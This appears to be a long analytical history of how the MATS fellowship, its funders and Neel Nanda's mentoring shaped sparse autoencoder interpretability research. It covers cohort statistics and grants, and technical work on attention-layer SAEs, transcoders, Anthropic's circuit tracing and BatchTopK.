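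The dates are much weaker evidence on whether the programmes sped up the research. The burst of posts in June and July 2023 coincided with the start of the summer cohort, as the creation and amplification stories would predict. But it also followed Conjecture's encouraging update of 30 April, OpenAI's release of its scoring method by mid-May, and the open code released on 2 June. Any of these could have caused the burst, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

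The fellowships' visible contribution to SAE research up to October 2023 was Cunningham's work, some help from Hobbhahn, and a little early work by Pierre Peigné, a MATS participant who studied faster ways to start SAE training and supplied some of the code for the June replication. We can't learn much about the boom from so few people, and most of the growth that the fellowships might explain, including the jump in LessWrong posts in 2024, had not happened yet.

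## The MATS cohort of winter 2023 to 2024

The fifth MATS cohort started its research phase in Berkeley on 8 January 2024, three months after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. If fellowships drove the growth in SAE research, the effect should begin to show in this cohort. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the programme's staff described how they picked mentors and allocated places, and what the fellows studied. Although they were assessing their own programme, they were open about its problems, including that interpretability had taken up too much of it.

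### From mentors to places

The staff considered each prospective mentor's reputation, experience, alternative plans and likely effect on AI risk. They also considered whether the mentor's research agenda could lead to a new approach if the field turned out to need one, and how backing the mentor would change the ideas and people in the wider field.

Half of these six criteria are about the research agenda, so the staff were also approving a research subject when they accepted a mentor, although none of the criteria specifies a method.

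The last question prompted the staff's warning about steering the field. By their figures, a cohort had about 60 fellows and the field had about 500 technical researchers, so one cohort was equal to about 12% of the field. But MATS ran two cohorts a year, and the summer and winter cohorts together had 123 fellows, about a quarter of the field on the same estimate. Some fellows were presumably already among the 500, and others would leave research, so the real share was lower. Even so, a mentor list weighted toward one research area for two or three cohorts could change what a noticeable part of the field worked on.

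MATS decided separately how many fellows each mentor would get. It could not afford as many as its mentors wanted, so its executives gave out places based on their estimate of how much one more fellow would add under each mentor, up to a limit the mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first place might come ahead of an experienced mentor's eighth. Most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for, even though MATS and AI Safety Support had made room for about 18 more people by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour.

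The retrospective lists 23 mentors, although its opening says there were 20. One commenter counted about eight of the 23 as working on mechanistic interpretability. That count understates the share of the cohort working on the subject, because Neel Nanda, by his own account in the same discussion, had 10 fellows, while the other 22 mentors had 53 between them, or about 2.4 each. About one fellow in six therefore worked under Nanda, who had just spent a month teaching his fellows about SAEs, among other things.

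### Neel Nanda's training phase

Nanda's applicants had to spend about ten hours, and no more than 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. He then accepted 30 of them into a remote training phase, which ran from 20 November to 22 December 2023. Another 14 people audited it, knowing they could not go on to Berkeley.

For the first three weeks, the trainees watched Nanda do research live, brainstormed open problems with him and heard his lectures on SAEs and the field's core techniques. They also discussed four papers in reading groups. One introduced the indirect object identification task, which Cunningham and colleagues later used to test their SAEs. The other three came from Anthropic: an early mathematical account of how transformers work, *Toy Models of Superposition*, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, which was then seven to ten weeks old. The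 trainees also debated whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all.

They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint, working in pairs. Nanda chose 10 of the 30 to continue, based mainly on the results of the sprint. The pairs he accepted carried on with their sprint projects in Berkeley.

This schedule settled most of the topics in Nanda's stream before the research phase began. Trainees who wanted a place had two weeks to produce something good, right after learning about SAEs from Nanda, who would judge the result. SAEs suited a sprint well because they were quick to train and Nanda had already released two with a tutorial, so trainees had reasons to study them without being told to. Some pairs chose SAEs, and their projects are among the best-known SAE work by fellows.

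The training phase also reached many people who never became fellows. Including auditors, 44 people had access to its lectures and reading groups, but only 10 of them are included in the cohort's figures. Itamar Pres, a trainee from the previous summer, wrote that he finished his five weeks "eager to do more work" and had followed the field closely since. The staff chose that testimonial, so it is not typical, but it shows how a mentor's influence could extend beyond the programme's official output.

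MATS had no money to pay 15 of the participants, but they took part anyway. The auditors took part without any chance of a place. People who gave up weeks of their time on those terms were probably already curious about interpretability, although they may have needed a fellowship to do a full project.

### What the figures count

The staff and later commenters gave several figures for how much of the cohort's work was on interpretability, and they are easy to confuse.

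| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 429 | Applicants for winter 2023–24, of whom 63 became fellows |
| About a fifth | Final projects in summer 2023 that involved mechanistic interpretability |
| 37% | Winter talks that featured mechanistic interpretability |
| 52% | Winter talks that featured interpretability of any kind |
| 44% | Winter fellows' research on interpretability of any kind |
| 35% | Planned share of fellows' research on interpretability in summer 2024 |

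The talks were ten-minute presentations at the end of the research phase, and the whole first day was devoted to interpretability. Interpretability made up a larger share of the talks than of the research, probably because a talk could feature interpretability without being mainly about it.

Mechanistic interpretability's share of finished projects rose from a fifth in the summer cohort to 37% in the winter cohort, nearly doubling in about six months. This is the fairest comparison between the cohorts, since both figures describe finished projects and refer to mechanistic interpretability alone. *Towards Monosemanticity* came out between the two cohorts.

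The mix of subjects would have shifted between summer and winter even if Anthropic had published nothing that autumn, because most of the mentors changed. Only six of the 15 summer mentors came back for the winter, and 17 of the winter's 23 had not mentored in the summer. Those who left included Owain Evans, who supervised work on testing what models can do. Such tests, together with demonstrations of worrying behaviour, made up a third of the summer's projects but only 18% of fellows' research in the winter. The new mentors included Adrià Garriga Alonso and Jessica Rumbelow, who both worked on interpretability.

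The paper may also have helped some of those mentors be selected, by making interpretability look more promising to the staff or the experts they consulted. If so, some of its effect came through the choice of mentors, and two cohorts are too few to separate the effect of the paper from the effect of mentor selection.

Applications didn't rise immediately either. MATS had 461 applicants for summer 2023 and 429 for the winter, though some of the winter applicants may have applied too early for the paper to influence them. MATS reported 1,220 applicants for the next round, in summer 2024, but by then people had many other reasons to want to work on AI safety.

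None of these figures is specific to SAEs. Interpretability includes work that does not depend on SAEs, such as new mentor Jesse Hoogland's research on how structure forms inside a network during training. Mechanistic interpretability is narrower, but it also covers tracing how particular parts of a model carry out a task. The 37% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of talks about SAEs, which could be much lower.

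Lee Sharkey, who led the early SAE work at Conjecture, was a mentor again, and the fellows themselves invited Logan Riggs, one of Cunningham's co-authors, to speak. These facts suggest some interest in SAEs specifically, but they don't show what percentage of the fellows shared it.

### What the fellows would otherwise have done

At the start of the programme, staff asked the fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist. 24% said alignment research without a mentor, 21% a job at a technology company that did not involve alignment, 13% alignment research with a mentor, and 13% classes. Alignment research here means almost any technical work on making AI systems do what people intend.

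If each fellow gave one answer, 37% expected to do alignment research anyway. The staff write in their summary that fellows could give several answers, but in the full text they quote an instruction to pick the category that fitted best. If fellows could give several, the two groups that make up the 37% might overlap, and the total could be as low as 24%.

The drop since the summer, when half of the fellows named independent research, probably means very little, because the summer fellows could choose more than one answer and many did.

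The survey has bigger problems as evidence about SAEs. The fellows were predicting what they would have done without the fellowship, and they had just won a place they wanted. The results are not broken down by mentor, so they don't show how Nanda's ten fellows answered. One fellow wrote "I'd be doing similar research but more independently and with less mentorship", which fits the path explanation, but others expected to be in ordinary software jobs.

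Without MATS, another fellow would have gone to the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running that same winter. Taking away MATS alone might therefore have changed little compared with taking away every programme of this kind.

The survey also doesn't cover who would have taken a fellow's place. MATS turned away more than 360 applicants, and the staff thought the best of them were "generally quite talented". When the staff asked about the biggest difference mentoring had made, one mentor guessed that without it two fewer people would have done this sort of fellowship, though not necessarily the same two.

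The stipend does not seem to have been decisive for many fellows. In a survey of alumni, 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The average alumnus would have accepted $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that winter's fellows received. The staff noted that these answers were biased because people who needed more money had never joined. Still, 38% of the winter fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the others chose their peers. These answers suggest that supervision and company mattered more to fellows than income.

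Of the mentors who answered, 74% said mentoring took time from their projects outside MATS. On MATS's fundraising page, Nanda wrote that he had mentored many more people than he would have on his own. If MATS increased the amount of SAE research that winter, it most likely did so by getting Nanda and Sharkey to supervise more people than they otherwise would have.

### Who paid for the programme

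Open Philanthropy had been funding MATS since before the boom. Its earliest 2023 grant for the programme went to Conjecture for a London extension of the third cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*. The grant was for hosting fellows and had no stated connection with SAEs, although Conjecture had published its first SAE results four months earlier. Open Philanthropy then supported the summer 2023 cohort through AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends.

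Open Philanthropy divided its funding for the winter cohort between two organisations. Its grant to AI Safety Support was close to the cost of ten weeks of stipends for 63 fellows, which would be about $756,000 at $30 an hour. It gave a larger sum to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that worked with AI Safety Support on the programme. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the larger grant on its website as *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*.

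Two Open Philanthropy entries from 2024, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, are probably separate grants, although they cover the same two rounds in almost the same words. The recipients, months and amounts all differ, and Open Philanthropy had divided the winter money in a similar way. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a public list of its donations, also shows $3 million arriving on 11 June 2024 from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. That is more than the whole grant to AI Safety Support, so it must be other money. The two entries total $5.76 million.

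The last grant of 2024 covered research costs for the cohort that began the following winter (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*).

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of the third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Summer 2023 cohort | Open Philanthropy |
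| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,641,368 | MATS programme | Good Ventures |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh rounds | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh rounds | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research costs, winter 2024–25 | Good Ventures |

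The table totals about $11.3 million, excluding a separate grant to the Berkeley charity for the summer of 2023. MATS lists a larger single payment, of $11.8 million, on 23 July 2025. This may be the first instalment of a $23.6 million award attributed to Open Philanthropy in May 2025, since it is half that amount. The money arrived after the boom and cannot have caused it.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported both MATS itself and individual fellows. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) lists $316,000 for the programme in June 2022, before anyone at MATS was working seriously on SAEs. After the winter cohort's research phase, the fund made grants to fellows who wanted to stay for the four-month extension. Of the 42 who applied, 30 succeeded, and five others already had grants they could use. MATS treated outside funding as a sign of quality when deciding who could stay.

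### Whether any funder chose SAEs

Open Philanthropy's grant pages do not mention SAEs. The pages for the spring and summer of 2023 describe MATS as a programme in AI alignment. Those from November 2023 onward are the most specific about research topics, referring to "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". This was probably a standard description. It is a poor guide to what the money paid for, because MATS had hardly any research at the time on governance, the study of the rules and institutions that could make AI safer.

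The LTFF had a better opportunity to choose. Fellows had to explain in their research plans which risk they were addressing and how their project would help. The staff had designed the plan around the fund's application form, and many fellows reused parts of their plans when they applied. The fund could therefore judge an SAE project on its merits before paying for it. But it approved 71% of applicants, all of whom a mentor had already selected, so it was probably mostly confirming the mentors' choices. That figure combines all subjects, so the fund could still have preferred SAE projects.

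Tristan Hume, a regrantor for Manifund, had the closest connection to the method because he co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*. MATS singled him out when it thanked the donors who had made the winter programme possible. In total, Manifund donations paid about $190,000 for 8.5 extra fellows, at $22,400 each.

Hume's stated reason was that he was impressed by people he had met at MATS, such as Marius Hobbhahn. Someone in his position could have used the money to get more people working on his team's method, but he did not give that as a reason.

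Hume did mention the method when he explained a different grant. In the summer of 2023 he, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch jointly gave $310,000 to Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn had co-founded. According to Manifund's *What we're funding weeks 2-4*, Hume wrote that he trusted the founders partly because Hobbhahn and Sharkey had "significantly contributed to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning". He was also enthusiastic about Apollo's plans to test models for dangerous capabilities, and liked research that outsiders could do without huge amounts of computing power. The regrant had grown to $335,000 by December, but Manifund acknowledges in *Regranting in 2026* that it came after about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

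There is no sign that any funder paid MATS to produce SAE research. The funders backed mentors and promising young researchers, and the mentors introduced the topic. The funding still may not have been neutral, because the same few people had several roles. Hubinger worked at Anthropic, mentored for MATS and gave out grants through Manifund. Ryan Kidd, who co-directed MATS, became a Manifund regrantor in the summer of 2023. In a group that small, a shared belief that Anthropic's research was important could influence who got money, even if it appeared in no grant description.

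### The dispute over the mix of mentors

The staff concluded that mechanistic interpretability was "relatively over-represented" in the winter cohort. For the next round, they intended to reduce its share and support more work on evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave; scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check themselves; and control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their users. The staff also planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors.

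They gave balance as their reason. They still described both applicants and mentors as strongly interested in interpretability, and they did not criticise SAEs or cite any disappointing result.

Akash, an AI policy worker, argued in the comments that MATS shapes what its fellows care about and that the cohort's interests were "not an immutable characteristic of the world". Akash wanted far more governance research and pointed to ERA, another fellowship, which planned to have two-thirds of its fellows on governance projects.

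Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit governance mentors. It had approached seven people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. Before the 2024 rounds it approached 25 people and heard from seven more who might mentor. When another reader asked why the next round still had so many interpretability mentors, Kidd cited the subject's popularity among 1,331 applicants and 54 prospective mentors who had stated their interests.

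Kidd's figures show that MATS was not forcing interpretability on reluctant people. They are weaker evidence of what those people would have wanted without MATS, because they cover only applicants, many of whom probably knew what kind of research the programme supported. Kidd conceded something similar about the fellows, writing that they mostly wanted to stay with their current research agendas but had also been intensely selected for them.

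Akash's comparison has a similar weakness. ERA shows that a fellowship can fill its places with governance researchers, but it may have attracted different applicants. The argument was also about governance versus technical research, and even a MATS with many more governance mentors could have given Nanda ten fellows.

Kidd said that MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44% of fellows' research to 35% and increase oversight and control from 17% to 27%. The staff could not have planned this shift if demand alone had set the mix, so they had some control over it. But the change was modest, interpretability would still be the largest subject, and Kidd said the plan depended on which mentors were available.

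A smaller share did not necessarily mean fewer people. In the winter cohort, 44% of 63 fellows is about 28, and 35% of a cohort of 80 is also 28. By the commenter's count, the number of mechanistic interpretability mentors was about to rise from roughly 8 of 23 to 11 of 39.

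## Sparse autoencoder projects by Neel Nanda's fellows

When Neel Nanda's trainees started in November 2023, his published work on SAEs was less than two months old. It was mainly a replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which left him with working code, trained SAEs and several things he could not explain. These were useful for supervising 30 people who needed a two-week project.

### Nanda's replication of Anthropic's paper

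In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. Training took about 12 hours on a single A6000 graphics card. Nanda replicated Anthropic's central result. He excluded the latents that rarely fired and examined the first eight that remained. Six seemed interpretable, including one for headline-style capitals and one for phrases like "and I".

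When he replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 92% of the benefit it got from the layer. Later projects used the same measure, called loss recovered. A score of 0% means the model does as badly as it would if the layer's output were all zeros. Replacing the activations with their average, which carries no information about the text, already scores 25%, so figures on this scale look better than they are, though 92% is still a good result.

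About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and Nanda found that nearly all of these detected the same direction. On one input, 95% of them fired. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, learned the same direction, so it was probably not an accident of one training run. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant. When he forced a new SAE to avoid it, another cluster of rare latents formed around a different direction.

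A commenter suggested that these latents were dying. If a latent does nothing useful, training pushes it to fire as rarely as possible, and one direction may be best for that. Anthropic's researchers also addressed the problem in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, a note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread website, and credited Nanda's replication for the observation that the rare latents were very similar.

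Nanda also reported that he had failed to keep the dictionary directions at unit length, a bug he thought might have affected his other results.

He found that, for a typical latent, the direction that detected it and the direction that represented it had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, which supported Anthropic's decision to keep the encoder and decoder matrices separate. After training his SAEs, he also realised that he could have used the layer's 512-number output instead of its 2,048 neurons. That would have made the SAE four times smaller, probably without losing anything the model used.

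The post does not mention MATS, but within weeks a pair of trainees in Nanda's stream used another SAE he had trained to help explain their own.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention layers

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and an MLP. The attention part consists of several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP contains the neurons and processes each token separately. Anthropic had trained SAEs on MLP neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues had worked mainly on the residual stream. Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski spent their two-week sprint trying SAEs on attention.

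They described the results on 16 January 2024, eight days after the research phase opened, in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). Their SAE was a standard one with a different input:

x = [z₁, z₂, …, z_H]

Here zₖ is the output of head k, and x is the outputs of all H heads laid end to end, before the model mixes them together. Each latent's direction dᵢ then splits into H pieces, one for each head, and the length of a piece shows roughly how much that head contributes:

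share of head k in latent i = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + … + ‖dᵢ,_H‖)

In a model with two heads, a latent whose pieces have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 would get 57% of its direction from the first head. An SAE trained on the mixed output would probably have found the same latents, but connecting them to heads would have been harder.

Kissane and Krzyzanowski trained an SAE with 16,384 latents overnight on one A6000. About 12 latents were active on a typical token, and loss recovered was 87%. Of the first 50 latents, 38 ever fired, and they judged 82% of those interpretable.

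The researchers studied one latent in particular detail. It predicted "board" by induction, which means that when a token repeats, the prediction is whatever followed it last time. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the latent fires on the second "black". A single attention head accounted for 94% of the variance in its activity. Removing the latent made the model's predictions worse, and 82% of that damage occurred where "board" was the correct next token.

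They then searched for similar latents and found 586 candidates, of which 450 passed an automatic test for induction-like behavior. Only 3 of 500 other latents passed. A model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens might have one such latent for every token. If there are several families of latents that large, an SAE that captured them all could be impractically large.

In June, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to every layer of GPT-2 small, a model with about 100 million parameters. Kissane and colleagues judged 80% of the latents interpretable on average, from 60% in the worst layer to 97% in the best. They examined only 30 latents per layer, so a result of 80% in one layer is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 92%. Their only SAE for a larger model, Gemma 2B, had about 90 latents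 active at a time and recovered 75% of the loss, making it the least sparse and least accurate of the set.

The most convincing result concerns indirect object identification, a task that Cunningham and colleagues had also used. If a sentence says that John and Mary went somewhere and John then handed something over, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads were involved and found that some passed on a "positional signal" about the repeated name, but they did not know what the signal contained.

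Kissane and colleagues removed latents one at a time and found three in one layer that mattered. All three seemed to respond to a repeated name depending on whether its first appearance came before or after the word "and". They then tested, without using the SAE, whether the model relied on this position. They replaced the outputs of two attention layers, at the repeated name, with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra text in two places but kept the first appearance of the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

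The researchers drew the hypothesis from the SAE and supported it with an independent experiment, so the finding does not depend on the latents being real features. The same is true of their result on two induction heads in GPT-2 small that had seemed redundant. From the latents, they hypothesized that one of the heads performs induction only when at least two tokens match. When they left only one matching token, that head's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

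Krzyzanowski also inspected the top ten latents for all 144 heads in the model. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single role, so the team estimated that about 90% have several. This estimate is much less certain, because it rests on one person's reading of ten latents per head. The project also leaves out half of what attention does, because it explains what a head copies but not how it selects the positions to copy from.

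According to the post and the paper, Nanda suggested the idea. He and Arthur Conmy, one of his former fellows, supervised the work. MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund supported parts of it.

Others soon did comparable work. The March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of the interpretability team's informal notes, describes a study by He, Ge and colleagues, who trained SAEs on attention outputs in a network that plays Othello. Kissane and colleagues also list two other studies. One, by several of the Othello researchers, found latents related to "and" in the same name task. The other, by a separate group, used SAEs on several parts of a model, including attention, to trace its computations. Kissane and colleagues also thank Keith Wynroe for independently making related observations. Without the sprint, SAEs on attention layers would probably have appeared a month or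 two later. The detailed study of GPT-2 small would have been less certain, since two people spent months inspecting the model for it.

A team at Google DeepMind, where Nanda leads interpretability research, built on an early draft and scaled the method to models with 7 billion parameters. The first outside notice came in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, where Joshua Batson and Nicholas Turner wrote that they were glad to see "our enthusiasm" for dictionary learning spread, and gave the fellows' post as an example. By June, Kissane and colleagues considered SAEs so widely used that they did not count applying one to attention as their main contribution.

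### Transcoders

An SAE shows what a layer's output contains but not how the layer computed it. This is manageable for attention, because once the attention pattern is set, the rest is addition and multiplication by fixed weights. It is harder for an MLP, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Nanda's replication had found that about 92% of latents were spread across many neurons, so tracing a latent back through the layer means dealing with thousands of nonlinear steps at once.

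Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, posted on 30 April, got around this by replacing the layer instead of describing its output. A transcoder reads the activation x that enters the MLP and tries to predict what comes out:

c = ReLU(Ex + b), ŷ = Dc

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + α‖c‖₁

The matrix E detects latents, and D writes out their directions. A transcoder has the same architecture and sparsity penalty as an ordinary SAE. The only difference is in the first term of the loss, which uses MLP(x) where a standard SAE uses x. Dunefsky and colleagues compare an SAE to a debugger that reads out a program's variables, and a transcoder to a tool that replaces a subroutine with a readable approximation.

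Because each latent now connects an input direction to an output direction, tracing becomes simple. The contribution of latent i in an earlier layer to latent j in a later one, along the direct path between them, is

cᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction the earlier latent writes and eⱼ the direction the later one looks for. The code cᵢ depends on the text. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If an earlier latent has code 2 and the dot product is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the later latent before the ReLU. A latent with a dot product of 0.9 adds nothing when it is inactive. The researcher can find the largest contributions to a latent, then the largest contributions to each of those, and so on back to the words of the prompt.

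Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two methods by training eight SAEs and eight transcoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with different sparsity penalties. The transcoders' trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was about the same or slightly better. This surprised the team, because imitating a computation seems harder than copying its result. Of the first 30 live latents in one transcoder, 29 showed a recognisable pattern. Five of those fired on a single token, and four on different forms of one verb. The people who trained the transcoder also judged its latents, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

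Replacing all 12 MLPs with transcoders did much more damage. The average loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, so perplexity rose from about 36 to 69. The transcoders clearly did not reproduce some of what the MLPs do. This is hard to see in single-layer tests on GPT-2 small, because even replacing the tested layer's output with its average does little harm.

The team then tested the tracing method by trying to work out what a latent responded to without looking at any text that activated it. One latent traced back to semicolons, an opening bracket, surnames and years, so they guessed that it fired on semicolons inside academic citations. They then checked the text and found they were right. They also published an incorrect guess about a latent that responds to economic statistics.

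The fixed part of the formula may be of limited use by itself. The team ranked earlier latents by the dot product alone, and again by their average contribution on real text. The two top-ten lists shared six latents in one test and only three in another. For the top 50, the overlap fell to 44% and 14%. The weights therefore give a rough idea of which connections matter, but this still depends mostly on the text.

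In June 2024, the same three researchers published a longer paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They extended the comparison to models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, accuracy and interpretability.

Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged that they did not invent transcoders. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, had discussed the idea under the name "input-output SAEs". In Anthropic's January update, about three months before the fellows' post, Adly Templeton, Batson and two colleagues reported training models to predict an MLP's output from its input. They also identified the main advantage, that this would make circuit analysis much easier. The fellows had heard the name "transcoders" "through the MATS grapevine" and did not know who coined it.

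The post credits Nanda with the initial idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer latents. The June paper thanks Batson for the discussion that inspired the work. Both can be true, and together they suggest that the idea passed from Anthropic to Nanda to his fellows. Dunefsky and Chlenski did the work in Nanda's winter stream and its extension, and Dunefsky also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

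The fellows' contribution was to test whether the idea worked. In January, Anthropic could not yet say whether its versions produced better or worse latents than ordinary SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues made that comparison, wrote the tracing algorithm, and released their code along with 12 trained transcoders.

### What Anthropic's circuit tracing owes to the fellows

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) used a version of transcoders to trace the steps by which a language model produces a particular answer. The researchers studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using up to 30 million latents, whereas Nanda's fellows had worked on models that a student could run.

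Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. A latent reads from one layer, as before, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)c(1) + D(2→ℓ)c(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)c(ℓ)

Here c(1) is the list of codes in layer 1, and D(1→ℓ) holds the directions that layer's latents write into layer ℓ. An ordinary transcoder has only the last term. The extra terms shorten the traces, because one latent can represent a concept that persists through ten layers, instead of ten near-copies.

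For each prompt, the team draws a graph whose nodes are mostly active latents and whose edges show how much one node contributes to another. Given a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting its own initial. The full graphs are too large to read, so the team prunes them, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graphs explain.

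When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaces all the MLPs, the resulting model's top prediction matches the original's on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction for the transcoder's errors, which makes the outputs match exactly. The two models may still reach the answer in different ways, so the researchers also check the graphs by altering latents and observing what changes.

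Ameisen and colleagues give the fellows substantial credit for the tracing procedure, but not for the idea of a transcoder. They write that the core logic for building the graph is "essentially the same as that of Dunefsky et al.", extended to cross-layer transcoders.

*Circuit Tracing* also traces the approach to Anthropic's 2021 mathematical account of transformers, which discussed how to extend its analysis to MLPs. Nanda co-authored that account and later assigned it to his trainees. Batson, who had co-written the January note and inspired the fellows' project, was the corresponding author of *Circuit Tracing*. Hoagy Cunningham, the MATS fellow on the September 2023 SAE paper, was another author.

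Anthropic already had the main idea, the motive, the mathematics and the computing power to test them, so a fellowship did not give it its method. It would very probably have reached something similar without Dunefsky and Chlenski. But their results gave it good reason to think that transcoders would perform as well as SAEs, and a working procedure to extend. A reasonable guess is that this saved Anthropic a few months. Their work helped researchers outside Anthropic more, because the January note came without code or measurements.

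The two projects also share a weakness in that they treat each head's attention pattern as fixed, so they show what information moved between words but not why. In the "DAG" example, "National" appears to have little influence, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, an effect their method cannot detect.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) extends transcoders beyond language, applying the same loss and tracing formula to models trained on data from individual cells. The researchers prefer transcoders to SAEs for explaining a model's general behaviour because part of each connection does not depend on the input, which is the reason Dunefsky and colleagues gave.

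### BatchTopK and whether latents are basic units

In the summer 2024 round, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask worked with Nanda on the more technical problem of controlling sparsity. The usual L1 penalty controls it only indirectly, so a researcher who wants about 30 active latents per token has to try several penalty strengths. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. In June 2024, OpenAI researchers published a large study of TopK SAEs, which drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token. This fixes the number of active latents, but every token gets the same number, whether it is a comma or part of a difficult technical term.

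About six weeks later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda posted a modification they called BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest codes in the whole batch:

c₁, …, cₙ = the n × k largest entries of Ex₁ + b, …, Exₙ + b, with all others set to zero

The average is still k, but the number can vary from token to token. With two tokens and k = 2, for example, one token could have 3 and the other 1.

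| | Codes before selection | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second token | 2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 0.5 | 2 |

TopK keeps the same number of codes for every token, so it can discard a code of 3 on one token while keeping a code of 0.5 on another. BatchTopK avoids this by keeping the largest codes across the whole batch. After training, the SAE uses a single fixed threshold instead, so that a token's codes don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

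In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2024), the three reported that their version reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK at the same average sparsity. It did about as well as Google DeepMind's JumpReLU and was easier to tune because the user sets the sparsity directly. This is a modest, practical improvement. More accurate reconstruction does not by itself make the latents more interpretable or more likely to be the features the model uses. In 2025, Bussmann and Nanda used BatchTopK again in their work on Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes.

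Bussmann and Leask's other project was about what the latents are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued that the feature splitting described in *Towards Monosemanticity* does not eventually stop at a complete list of basic units. The paper grew out of work in Nanda's and Lee Sharkey's summer streams.

They first tested whether small dictionaries are complete by adding latents from a large SAE to a small one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so they contained information the small SAE had missed. Others only represented information already captured by the small SAE's latents, and could replace them.

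They then tested whether the latents in large dictionaries are basic, using what they called a meta-SAE. This is an SAE whose inputs are the directions in another SAE's dictionary:

dᵢ ≈ m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + …, with only a few of the m's above zero

Many of the decoder directions dᵢ broke down into a few shared parts, which should not happen if they were basic units. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. For one GPT-2 small SAE with 49,152 latents, a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents explained roughly 55% of the variance in the directions, with about four meta-latents active at a time.

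The Einstein example is hard to dismiss, but the meta-SAE test has a weakness. An SAE is designed to break down any input, and the meta-SAE relies on the same assumptions as the method it is used to examine. It also leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could be specific to Einstein. The first test is more reliable because it depends only on whether the reconstruction improves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task or look for basic units by other means.

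### How topics were chosen

The fellows who worked on the attention and transcoder projects say that Nanda had the idea for them. This is strong evidence that a mentor set the direction, particularly as the fellows had no reason to understate their own role. BatchTopK shows a different influence, since it starts from a method OpenAI had published only weeks earlier.

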